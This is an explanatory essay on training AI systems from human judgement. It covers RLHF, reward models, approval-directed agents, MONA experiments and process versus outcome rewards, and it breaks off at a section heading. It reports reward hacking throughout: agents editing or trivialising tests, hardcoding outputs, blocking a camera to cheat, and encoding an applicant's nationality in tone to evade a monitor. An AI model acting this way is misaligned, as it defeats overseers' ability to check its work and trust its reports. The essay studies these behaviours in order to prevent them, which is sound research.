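# Training AI systems on objectives that humans can judge

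## How human judgement becomes a training objective

Developers train an AI system by adjusting it until its behaviour scores well on some measure. For a chess program, the measure can be whether it wins, which the rules of chess settle. No such rules exist for answering a medical question or summarising a report, so developers ask people. A person writes the answer they would like to see, or says which of two answers is better, and the developers train the system on those replies. But people sometimes misjudge, and training reinforces whatever they approve of, including mistakes. Much of the research on this method therefore concerns what to ask people, how to check their judgements and how to help them judge better.

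The *policy* is the system being trained, viewed as a rule that turns inputs into outputs or actions. An *evaluator* is a person, or a model standing in for a person, whose judgements provide the training signal. In *reinforcement learning*, the policy produces outputs, receives a numerical *reward* for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kinds of output that received higher rewards.

### Tasks without a score

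Games suit AI research because they have a built-in measure of success. Atari games display points, and a match of Dota 2 or StarCraft II ends with a winner. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) contrasts games with answering email, writing software and running a business, where the objective exists only in the intentions of whoever wants the work done.

An engineer can try to write the intention down as a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. It is unclear how to write a formula that computes success from the robot's sensor readings, and a robot given a rough approximation often maximises the approximation without doing what its owner wanted. Common automatic measures have the same problem. Leike and colleagues mention BLEU, a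 standard score for machine translation, as a poor proxy that gives degenerate results when a system optimises it directly.

Training on human judgement assumes that judging an output is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues make this assumption only for "many tasks". They concede that it can fail when the output is only a yes or a no, since checking such an answer may take as much work as finding it. They propose requiring an explanation too, because a person can usually check an explanation more easily than produce one.

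### Imitation

The more direct way to use people is to have them do the task. A person receives a prompt and writes the response they would want. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far, and training treats each token of the person's response as the right prediction. For a prompt *x* and a demonstration made of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, the quantity to minimise is

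$$\text{loss} = -\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where π is the probability that the policy gives to the demonstrator's next token. At a probability of 25% a token adds 1.39 to the loss; at 50% it adds 0.69. Training nudges the policy's parameters to bring the total down, over many demonstrations, until the policy tends to write what the demonstrators would have written. Practitioners call this supervised fine-tuning. Nothing in the formula refers to quality: a demonstrator's factual slip is a target on the same footing as their best sentence.

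To make InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that follows instructions, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations and rank outputs. It first fine-tuned GPT-3 on a demonstration set of about 13,000 prompts (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

Imitation requires someone who can demonstrate the task. Christiano and colleagues give the example of robots with many joints and nonhuman bodies, whose behaviour people can judge but cannot easily control. The demonstrator's skill also limits imitation, since copying a mediocre player does not train a policy to play well. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues added human comparisons to expert demonstrations and trained agents on nine Atari games without using the game score. The combination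 beat pure imitation in seven games and exceeded human play in two.

### Comparisons, the reward model and RLHF

Christiano and colleagues wanted to train behaviour that people can recognise but not necessarily perform, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. They showed a person two video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. Each comparison took three to five seconds on average, but a policy may practise for thousands of hours, and nobody can grade all of it. So the researchers fitted a second neural network to the comparisons and used its output as the reward. Such a network is called a *reward model*. It is trained to predict evaluators' verdicts so that the policy's training can continue without asking them each time. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of feedback was enough for the backflip.

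Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for language models now has three standard stages, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. The figures below are from InstructGPT.

1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** Developers train a pretrained model on demonstrations, as described above.
2. **Reward modelling.** The fine-tuned model writes several responses to the same prompt, and people compare them. InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine responses at a time, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt, over 33,000 prompts. The reward model learns to predict which response of a pair the labeller preferred.
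3. **Policy optimisation.** The policy answers a further set of prompts (31,000, with no human labels), the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards higher scores.

Stage two has to turn comparisons into numbers, and the usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for deriving scores from pairwise contests. Give each output a score *r*. The probability that an evaluator prefers output A to output B is then

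$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Scores of 11 and 10 give the same 73%, because only the difference matters. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

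Researchers fit the scores by finding the ones that make the known verdicts most probable under the formula. The loss for a single comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual verdict. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the loss is 0.31 when the evaluator chose A and 1.31 when the evaluator chose B, so a surprising verdict changes the scores more than an expected one. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make mistakes even on obvious pairs. This assumption lowers the predicted probability of A in the example from 73% to 71%, and it keeps any prediction from exceeding 95%, however large the difference in score.

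Under the formula, the score gap measures how reliably evaluators pick A over B, not how much better A is. A small improvement in tone that every evaluator notices can produce a larger gap than a serious factual correction that only half of them catch.

In stage three, developers do not let the policy chase the score without limit. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the model that stage one produced. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the objective as

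$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\hat r(y)] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of the starting model, and τ sets the price of drifting. The best policy under this objective multiplies each output's original probability by exp(*r*/τ) and rescales. Take two outputs that the starting model produced equally often, with scores one point apart. At τ = 1 the optimised policy produces the better-scoring one 2.7 times as often. At τ = 0.1 the ratio is about 22,000 to 1. A low price therefore turns a mild preference into a near certainty, which is fine if the reward model is right about that pair. Ouyang and colleagues added their penalty to limit over-optimisation of the reward model.

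Labellers preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model to those of the equally large GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. They also preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should come only from the supplied text, InstructGPT invented facts about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). But most of the evidence consists of labellers' preferences, which the model was trained to satisfy. To check whether it had merely learned the tastes of its own labellers, Ouyang and colleagues brought in others who had produced no training data, and they favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate. The original labellers agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons. In a related test, reward models predicted the preferences of labellers whose data they were trained on 72% of the time, and those of other labellers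 70% of the time.

In practice, developers repeat the cycle. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes RLHF in production as a continuing process, with preference data and reward models that keep changing. Christiano and colleagues found a reason to do this in 2017, when collecting new comparisons during training kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

### Approval, considered approval and truth

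A reward model predicts what evaluators approve of under the conditions in which they gave their verdicts. This can differ from what they would approve of after more thought, which can in turn differ from what is true or good. For example, evaluators might compare answers to whether a particular injury amounts to medical malpractice, a question that *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) uses for another purpose. An evaluator with no training in medicine or law and only a few minutes may well choose the answer that reads better. The same person might choose the other answer if given the full records, expert advice and a month to think. Even that verdict could still be wrong if the records omit something that happened in the operating theatre.

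*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives several reasons why people's quick answers are worse than their considered ones. People have cognitive and ethical biases, they lack specialist knowledge, and some questions, such as which transit system is best for a city, take more thought than the available time allows. The correct answer may also depend on a community's customs, so one person cannot find it by introspection. The paper proposes defining the target as the answer a person would give with all these limits removed, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. It adds that this notion may not be well defined for actual people, whose moral judgements come from a messy mix of processes in which reasoning plays only a limited part.

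The paper notes that philosophers dispute whether anything is objectively good, and that in any case nobody can yet train on objective goodness. Truth is easier to work with because, for some questions, researchers have a *gold label*, the best available record of the right answer. They hide it from the evaluators and use it to check their judgements.

Ouyang and colleagues say that they aligned InstructGPT to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than to human values more broadly. The labellers had not written most of the prompts and had to guess what the users meant. During training, the labellers put helpfulness to the user first, but for the final evaluation the researchers told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". The labellers' judgements therefore depended on their instructions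 as well as on who they were. Judgements also depend on what is being judged, since evaluators can rate a finished answer or approve a single action before its results are known.

*Reward hacking* occurs when a policy gains reward by exploiting errors in the training signal instead of doing the task better. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, describe AI systems that edit the test cases in a faulty programming exercise so that the tests always pass. When a person supplies the signal, the policy can exploit mistakes in that person's judgement by giving answers that sound right but are wrong. It can do so without intending to deceive. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* points out that a system trained on human verdicts might have no notion of truth apart from the answers people rate best.

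### Where people still supply the signal

For mathematics and programming, developers now have an alternative to human verdicts. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the output by comparing a final answer with the known solution, running a proof through a proof checker, or executing code against tests. Li and colleagues count such rewards among the main drivers of recent progress. *RubricHub* (2026) observes that the method needs a clear right answer, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, concludes that the vast majority of real-world tasks have none that a program can check. Even when a task has one, somebody has to decide what to reward besides correctness, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists style, consistency and length as possible additions.

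Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to some of the remaining tasks. A rubric is a list of criteria for a given prompt, such as factual correctness or tone. A language model checks a response against each criterion, and a formula combines the results into one reward. This makes the standard explicit, but the quality of the reward depends on the model applying the rubric, a dependency that *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* calls strong. Rubric-based rewards can also depend on comparisons. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains the model that writes the rubrics and the model that applies them on pairs of responses with a recorded preference, the form of data that RLHF uses.

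The large laboratories still collect human preferences directly. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that the company uses outside platforms to engage workers who help improve its models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes preference data used during reinforcement learning in the training corpus. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists human-preference data alongside data for problem-solving and theorem-proving, and includes reinforcement learning from "human and critic feedback" among its safety measures, without giving proportions. Smaller projects can reuse existing human judgements. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, keeps an RLHF stage but gathers no new human labels for it. A public reward model issues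 all the rewards, so any human judgement in this stage comes from the data used to train that model.

The remaining tasks are those that no program can check and people cannot judge well unaided. Li and colleagues imagine an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science and makes many choices its instructions never mentioned. It might compute hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and report only the most surprising one, and an expert reading the finished paper would struggle to tell. *Scalable oversight*, also called amplified oversight, refers to methods of supervising AI on work too hard or too long for unaided evaluators. In 2018, Leike and colleagues proposed one such method, in which models already trained on human feedback help the user evaluate the next model. Another is debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a weaker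 judge decides.

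## Choosing what people judge: actions, steps or outcomes

Suppose a company trains an AI agent to fix bugs in its software. The agent reads the code, writes out its reasoning about the cause, edits files, runs tests and submits a patch. The developers can reward the outcome, for instance by checking that the bug is gone and nothing else has broken. They can instead ask an evaluator to rate each action, such as an edit or a command, when the agent proposes it, or to check each step of the written reasoning. An agent rewarded only for the outcome may learn to weaken the tests that measure it. If the developers reward the evaluator's *approval* of each action, meaning a rating given before anyone knows the results, the agent learns to do what the evaluator finds sensible, which may fall short of the best it could do.

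### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano, who later led the 2017 work on learning from comparisons, made the case for judging actions in *Approval directed agents*, an essay from 2014. He contrasts two ways of choosing. A goal-directed agent takes the action that it expects to lead to the best results according to its goal. An approval-directed agent estimates how an *overseer* (Christiano's word for the evaluator) would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating:

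$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}[\text{rating}(a)].$$

The overseer does not have to rate every action, because the agent predicts the ratings. One person can therefore oversee many agents. The agent can also predict how the overseer would rate an action under conditions that would be impractical in reality, such as having several hours to think about every edit, or a staff of assistants.

The ratings have to reflect how much is at stake. Christiano imagines an agent deciding whether to drive across a bridge. The agent puts the chance of collapse at 1% and believes that the overseer knows whether the bridge will hold. If the overseer gives 1 to the best action and 0 to any other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting 0.01, so the agent crosses. Suppose instead that the overseer gives needless waiting 0.995, because it does little harm. Waiting then has an expected rating just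 above 0.995, compared with 0.99 for crossing, so the agent waits.

Christiano's main argument for judging actions is that nobody has to specify a goal about the distant future. An overseer who judges outcomes directly would in principle have to evaluate everything that follows from them, whereas one who judges actions only needs to recognise a reasonable next move. Mistakes should also be easier to correct. A capable agent with the wrong goal has a reason to hide the error from people who would fix it. If an overseer rates actions carelessly, Christiano expects careless work, which people would soon notice unless the overseer had approved of hiding it. An approval-directed agent can even help repair its own design if the overseer would approve of the repair.

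The drawback is that an action has to look good to both the agent and the overseer, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of the decisions. In chess, such an agent plays moves the overseer thinks are good. Christiano replies that the overseer can judge smaller decisions, such as which lines of play to explore, and that many of these decisions, judged well, could add up to a system much smarter than the overseer.

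Manipulation is a harder problem, since an agent that maximises ratings may exploit the overseer's mistakes. Christiano suggests extending approval to the agent's internal decisions, so that it would perform a calculation only if the overseer would approve. The agent would then never start searching for the overseer's blind spots. But he was unsure whether anyone could build an intelligent agent this way without goal-directed behaviour developing inside it, and called this probably the most important follow-up question. His later essay *Concrete approval-directed agents* concedes that gradient-based training and trial and error both work backwards from the desired external behaviour. They offer no obvious way to approve or disapprove of the agent's internal decisions.

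### Learning policies or learning goals

Other researchers objected that it would be easier to teach an AI system what people want than which decisions they approve of. Christiano's *Learn policies or goals?* answers three forms of this objection. The first is that a goal plus a model of the world is often the simplest description of good behaviour. For example, "working software that others can maintain" is shorter than a list of good edits. The second is that data about what people want and about what causes what is plentiful, while ratings of individual decisions are expensive. The third is that a system that seeks approval never decides better than its overseer can judge.

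Christiano regards the two approaches as complements. An approval-directed agent can use *inverse reinforcement learning* to infer a person's goals from their behaviour, then pursue those goals because the overseer would approve. It needs only enough ratings to confirm that the overseer generally approves of actions that lead to the results people want, and it can learn the rest by observation. The agent also treats the inferred goal as provisional. If it has inferred that its users want every test to pass, but predicts that they would object to its deleting the failing tests, it does not delete them.

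This is an argument about what a very capable learner could do, and no experiment supports it. It also doesn't remove the limit on the overseer's judgement. To address this, Christiano relies on the overseer working with another approval-directed agent, so that together they can evaluate what the person could not evaluate alone.

### Explanations, assistants and a version without amplification

*Concrete approval-directed agents* turns the idea into a procedure a programmer could implement, using two learning systems, here called the proposer and the challenger. The proposer suggests an action, and 99% of the time the system carries it out. In the other 1%, the challenger decides whether to object. If it does, a human operator scores the proposer on whether the action was a good idea and the challenger on whether the objection was appropriate. Before scoring, the operator can start more approval-directed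 agents to look for faults.

The procedure works only under demanding conditions. The AI must be able to explain its choices nearly as well as it makes them, in enough detail for someone to tell right actions from wrong ones. The operator, with help from the other agents, must be able to evaluate a proposal as if she were as smart as they are. And the proposer must not be able to learn bad actions that withstand criticism.

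Many systems fail the explanation requirement. It is much easier to train a drone's controller on how well the drone flies than to have it explain to a person why a particular motor command suits the situation. A coding agent can at least justify an edit in ordinary language. Christiano had more difficulty with resistance to manipulation. He once recommended passing every message to the operator through a slightly less intelligent filter, but dropped the idea when he realised that the stronger systems might communicate with the filter implicitly. Other agents can rebut a lie, but they can't help if a proposal threatens the operator or compromises her computer before she consults them.

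Christiano's wider plan depended on *amplification*, in which people use existing AI systems to help them train and judge more capable ones. Some researchers doubt that amplification can lead to very powerful AI, and a restatement from 2026 tries to defend approval-direction in a way they could accept. It starts from Abram Demski's 2018 comparison of two ways an agent could choose plans if it were able to rewrite the function that scores its results. An agent that chooses plans by the score they will eventually receive rewrites the function to return a high number, while an agent that scores plans with the current function gains nothing by rewriting it. Approval-direction replaces the function with a person, whose current judgment decides which plans are chosen. She would reject a plan to brainwash her, even if she might approve of it after being brainwashed.

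The restatement acknowledges two obstacles. A capable agent would consider billions of plans, so a learned model would have to judge them in the overseer's place, and its verdicts could drift from hers. The model also could not judge plans built on concepts that the overseer has never encountered. The restatement's evidence is an analogy with human pride. Someone who is proud of being honest, because a person they admire values honesty, will usually not trick that person into thinking them honest, even if certain the trick would work. This suggests that imagined present approval can guide an intelligent mind, but the restatement offers no plan for building such a motive into an AI system.

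### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned approval into a training objective and tested it. Their starting point is ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains the action *a* in situation *s* at step *i* on the immediate reward plus all the rewards expected to follow:

$$r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\Big],$$

where γ, at most 1, discounts later rewards. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It removes the sum and puts an overseer's judgement in its place:

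$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i).$$

Here *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The agent can still learn long plans, but it relies on the overseer's foresight to do so.

The method targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent's early actions make undeserved reward possible later. In one test environment, an agent reads a description of a programming problem and writes ten tests for it. It then writes a program and earns reward for passing its own tests. A language model rates the tests for correctness but is not instructed to check how much of the problem they cover. This rating counts a tenth as much as the program's score.

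Invented scores can illustrate the effect. If a model writes thorough tests rated 0.9 and then a program that passes seven of ten, its total reward is 0.09 + 0.70 = 0.79. If it writes trivial tests rated 0.6 and then a program that passes all ten, its total reward is 0.06 + 1.00 = 1.06. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore favours trivial tests. MONA trains the test-writing step on that step's own reward, which is 0.09 for thorough tests and 0.06 for trivial ones, so it favours thorough tests.

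Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control the present situation and its present rewards, but not later ones. The present rewards include approval, so the agent still gains by making an action look better than it is. They also stress that removing an incentive does not rule out the behavior, because an agent can stumble on a hack whose early steps happen to look good.

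### What the experiments found

In all three environments, the baseline was ordinary reinforcement learning with the same feedback. For the programming task, the researchers trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on 649 problems, with ten runs per method. They prompted it to act as a bad programmer because it otherwise solved such problems too well to improve. The ordinary agent scored higher than the MONA agent on self-written tests but lower on held-out tests that neither had written. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent answered a problem about sorting a list by writing the same test ten times, with a list already in order. Its program returned the input unchanged, whereas the MONA agent's program sorted the list.

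The loan task tested whether an agent would hide information from a monitor. The agent summarised a synthetic loan application and lost points if the monitor found any reference to the applicant's nationality. It then accepted or rejected the loan using only that summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The agent trained with MONA averaged roughly 0.4, and the one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning averaged more.

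The monitor found almost nothing in either case. But when the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the ordinary agent's performance dropped sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed about the same. The ordinary agent had learned to describe the same finances more harshly for English applicants than for Welsh ones. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality. The agent still hid the information in its tone. They suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training. If so, an agent may hide its reasons even when nobody penalises it for stating them.

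Camera Dropbox, the simplest environment, is a small grid on which the agent earns a point for each box that it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so the intended result is a single box. An agent can cheat by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports final rates from the data that the MONA team released:

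| Training | Cheated | Did the intended task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Farquhar and colleagues computed this perfect approval from a policy that already behaved as intended. The agent did the intended task less reliably when they added noise to the approval, and it cheated more often when they let it optimise over more steps. MONA also trained the cheating out of a policy that always cheated at the start, so the method can remove cheating as well as keep an agent from discovering it.

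The researchers planted the hacks in these environments. In an interview with David Lindner, who co-wrote the MONA paper, Daniel Filan objected that if trivial tests earned the same rating as thorough ones, MONA would give the agent no reason to prefer either (Filan (2025), in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*). Lindner thought the model rating the tests probably favoured comprehensive ones without being told to, and said the team had not tried rewarding correctness alone. He defended the set-up as a fair imitation of a person who cannot judge tests perfectly but finds ten identical ones odd. The team had hoped for realistic demonstrations but did not achieve them.

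MONA also does not prevent hacks that fit into one step. In the programming experiment, some agents wrote programs that recognised each test input and printed the expected output. The researchers penalised long programs to discourage this.

### Where the approval comes from

Better foresight makes an agent more capable, but some ways of obtaining it bring the hacking back. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a model that no longer learned and used the reward from its loan decision as the approval. The agent soon conveyed nationality through tone again, and that model's decisions followed the tone. The researchers conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on how it turns out.

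The most cautious overseer approves of an action only if it would help her finish the task herself, which excludes any plan she could not carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect that she should often go further and predict how useful the action will be to the agent. Traders in a prediction market might foresee more than she can, but they could notice that a summary conceals nationality and predict a high reward without giving the reason. The least cautious overseer lets the whole task play out and rewards the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

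Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that the problem can arise even when the overseer only imagines the outcome. In his example, as Filan retells it, an AI system writes the opening of a book. The overseer imagines a finished book that sells well and approves, without realising that it will be propaganda for AI. Lindner accepts that the highest-scoring policy under MONA could behave like this. He thinks training is unlikely to find that policy, because it gives the opening no credit for later sales unless the overseer foresees them.

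Filan concludes that the danger arises when an overseer foresees the payoff of an agent's actions but not how the agent will achieve it, for example when the agent sets up a company to meet a target by means that nobody has examined. An overseer who doesn't foresee the payoff has no reason to reward the preparations for it, and one who also understands the method can object to it. Lindner considers partial foresight less likely than the other two cases, but has no general answer to it.

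Heath tried replacing the perfect overseer in Camera Dropbox with a learned one. He trained simple classifiers to predict whether an action belonged to intended or cheating behaviour, and used their output as approval. The best run never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. As Heath notes, this is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that mostly fails has little opportunity to cheat. His runs were also short, with at most 3,072 training steps against about a million in the original, and he mostly did one run per setting. It is still unknown, even in this toy world, whether learned approval can produce an agent that is both competent and honest.

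### Scoring reasoning steps or final answers

Research on mathematics and programming has compared similar options, but to make training more effective. An *outcome reward* is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not. A *process reward* adds up scores for the intermediate steps. Process supervision and MONA both involve feedback on steps, but under process supervision the policy usually maximises the sum of the scores, so an early step still gains credit for setting up later ones. The ordinary agents in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments cheated when trained with this kind of feedback.

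In 2022 Uesato and colleagues studied feedback on steps and feedback on outcomes, using mathematical word problems. In 2023 Lightman and colleagues released PRM800K, a dataset of judgements on individual steps in mathematical solutions. They argued that feedback on steps produces more reliable reward models than feedback on outcomes alone, according to *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The same paper cites later work that found reward models trained on steps hard to build, because the way researchers generate and label the data can distort conclusions about the quality of the reasoning.

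Outcome rewards nevertheless spread quickly. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey, attributes this to their low cost and reliability, and gives the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek R1 as its example. But a single reward at the end does not show which step caused success or failure, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) adds that a policy can reach right answers through memorised patterns or superficial cues. It also warns that step rewards can encourage needlessly long reasoning.

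Training models only on outcomes may also teach them to judge steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to check solutions and rewarded only their final verdicts. Models from several families also became better at finding the first wrong step, though the gains were steadier in a model that already tended to check step by step. For mathematics, this weakens the case for paying people to label every step.

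When developers reward steps, the result depends on who or what scores them. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) compared a language model judge with a program that checked each intermediate claim. Two other language models rated the reasoning of the resulting systems, and both preferred the one trained with the program. The system trained on the judge's scores often wrote as if thinking aloud. The judge may have scored this self-questioning style highly because it looked careful, as a hurried person might.

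Even accurate scores can add up to the wrong incentive. Suppose the bug-fixing agent earns a small bonus each time it runs the tests. Each bonus looks reasonable on its own, but an agent that runs the tests fifty times and never fixes the bug may earn the most reward. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the general condition that every action with the highest total process reward, including any tied for highest, must be among those that are best for the outcome.

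Choosing what to judge is harder with software agents, because good procedure is a matter of opinion. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) describes a tool that awards points for patterns in an agent's actions, but someone has to decide which patterns a company wants. One scheme rewards agents for alternating between edits and tests, and another rewards them for submitting straight after the edits and penalises testing.

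Judges also struggle to tell which actions mattered. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied 499 episodes in which agents searched for the files relevant to a task. Judges who saw the whole record were systematically biased, and the researchers conclude that current evaluations often measure whether a step looks relevant to the task, not whether it contributed to the result. One alternative is to replay the task many times from each intermediate point and count the successes, but *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) considers this impractical for long tasks. The same paper found that models trained to predict success from a partial record can be sensitive to changes in the agent or the software around it.

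Still, some recent results favour judging steps. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports a 10.5% improvement in the share of programs that pass their tests when feedback covers individual lines. But that improvement is over the untrained base model, so it does not isolate the advantage over outcome rewards. *RLAnything* (2026) compares the two more directly. On tasks that involve operating a computer, agents trained only on a reward model's scores for each action outperformed agents trained on scripts that checked the final result. The reward model scored both the current action and its influence on what followed. This is close to the overseer's role in MONA, except that the policy was not restricted to one step at a time.

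### What speaks for each choice

Outcomes are the better target when the check is reliable and the agent cannot influence it. For a bug fix, hidden tests come closer to this than tests the agent wrote itself. Outcome rewards also allow an agent to learn good ideas that no evaluator would have approved in advance. In its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have made such a move difficult or impossible to learn. Filan is less sure, because expert commentators seemed to understand the move once they had seen it. He proposed training a Go program on the approval of a strong amateur to measure how far it could surpass its overseer.

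The case for approving actions is stronger when the agent can influence the evidence of its own success, or when nobody trusts the final measurement. Using approval need not reduce performance much. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do from each point onwards, an ideal MONA agent earns at least as much reward as the expert, so it can improve on imitation. Lindner is optimistic because he often recognises a good research proposal that he would not have thought of. But collecting approval is expensive, and in 2025 the team advised developers to rely on monitoring for current systems and keep MONA for more capable ones, or for cases where even rare hidden failures are unacceptable.

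Anyone who judges actions also has to decide how much counts as one action. RLHF for chatbots usually optimises one response at a time, which Lindner considers close to MONA already. For an agent that works all day, he suggests stopping after an hour and asking whether the approach is good. Longer steps allow better strategies but give the agent more room to do harm or mislead the evaluator within a single step.

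Scores for reasoning steps are most useful when a wrong argument can lead to a right answer and a program can check the intermediate claims, as in parts of mathematics. They help to locate errors and can speed up training. But if the policy maximises the sum of these scores, the bug-fixing agent still has an incentive to write easy tests for the code it will submit later.

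## Training the AI and the human demonstrator towards the same behaviour

A policy that maximises a score has an incentive to exploit mistakes in the score, whether it measures outcomes or approval. Imitation appears to avoid this problem. In his Arbital essay *Against mimicry*, Christiano describes a "copycat" agent, which predicts what its user would do and then does it. Its main attraction is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it would not scheme to take over the world unless its user would. But he concludes that the approach is seriously flawed, because an AI system often cannot do what its user does, and the closest behaviour it can manage may be useless. He later proposed that the human should change too, by doing the task in a way that the AI can copy.

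### When the closest copy is a failure

Christiano first answers two simpler objections. One is that it is unclear what it means for a person to be in the AI's situation. He answers that the person can operate the machine by remote control, so that the person and the AI produce outputs in the same format. The other is that the person may be bad at the task, such as controlling a robot's joints by hand. In that case, another AI system can assist by handling the basic movements, and the copycat can imitate the person and this assistant together.

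His main objection concerns a person training a robot to stack blocks. In 95% of trials the person stacks them in about three seconds. In the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in almost exactly the way the person does.

What the robot should do depends on how its designers measure imitation. One measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 if the robot and the person behave identically and 1 if they have no behaviour in common. Another is the KL divergence, which the penalty in RLHF also uses:

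$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_b P(b) \ln \frac{P(b)}{Q(b)},$$

where *b* runs over the possible behaviours. The order matters. KL(robot‖human) punishes the robot for doing things the person never does, while KL(human‖robot) punishes it for never doing things the person does.

If the robot always fails, the total variation distance is ½(0.95 + 0.95) = 0.95, and KL(robot‖human) is ln(1/0.05) = ln 20, or about 3.0. If it always stacks slowly, the distance is 1 and the divergence is infinite, because the person never takes ten seconds. By both measures, a robot that never stacks the blocks is closer to the person than one that always does. The table also includes a robot that stacks slowly 95% of the time and fails 5% of the time.

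| Measure (lower is better) | Always fails | Stacks slowly 95%, fails 5% | Always stacks slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |
| KL(robot‖human) | 3.0 | infinite | infinite |
| KL(human‖robot) | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| KL(human‖robot) if the robot also stacks in three seconds once in 1,000 trials | 6.36 | 6.51 | infinite |

Total variation is the same for the robot that always fails and the one that fails as often as the person, but minimising KL(robot‖human) favours the robot that always fails.

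Michael Cohen, who has defended imitation in several papers, was not persuaded. He argued that an imitator only has to approximate ideal prediction, which means reducing KL(human‖robot), as supervised fine-tuning does. Such an imitator would learn all of the person's abilities that it is capable of learning. He agreed that a poor approximation could fail in the way Christiano describes, but thought that asking for an imitator that simply solves the task amounts to wishing for safe AI.

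Cohen's measure, KL(human‖robot), does not solve the problem in Christiano's example. It is infinite for every policy available to the robot, because the robot never stacks in three seconds. If the robot did so by luck once in 1,000 trials, the measure would be finite for some policies, but constant failure would still come out slightly ahead. Slow stacking earns no credit because the person never does it. Cohen's reply works for a predictor that can come close to matching the person, which the robot in this example cannot do.

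A coarser description of the behaviour would solve this case. If the designers record only whether the blocks end up stacked, the robot that succeeds slowly 95% of the time is a perfect match. But someone then has to decide which differences matter, and Christiano saw no easy and principled way to do that. He wrote that the obvious response is to go back to maximising something, such as a rater's score for how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour.

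### A game with three players

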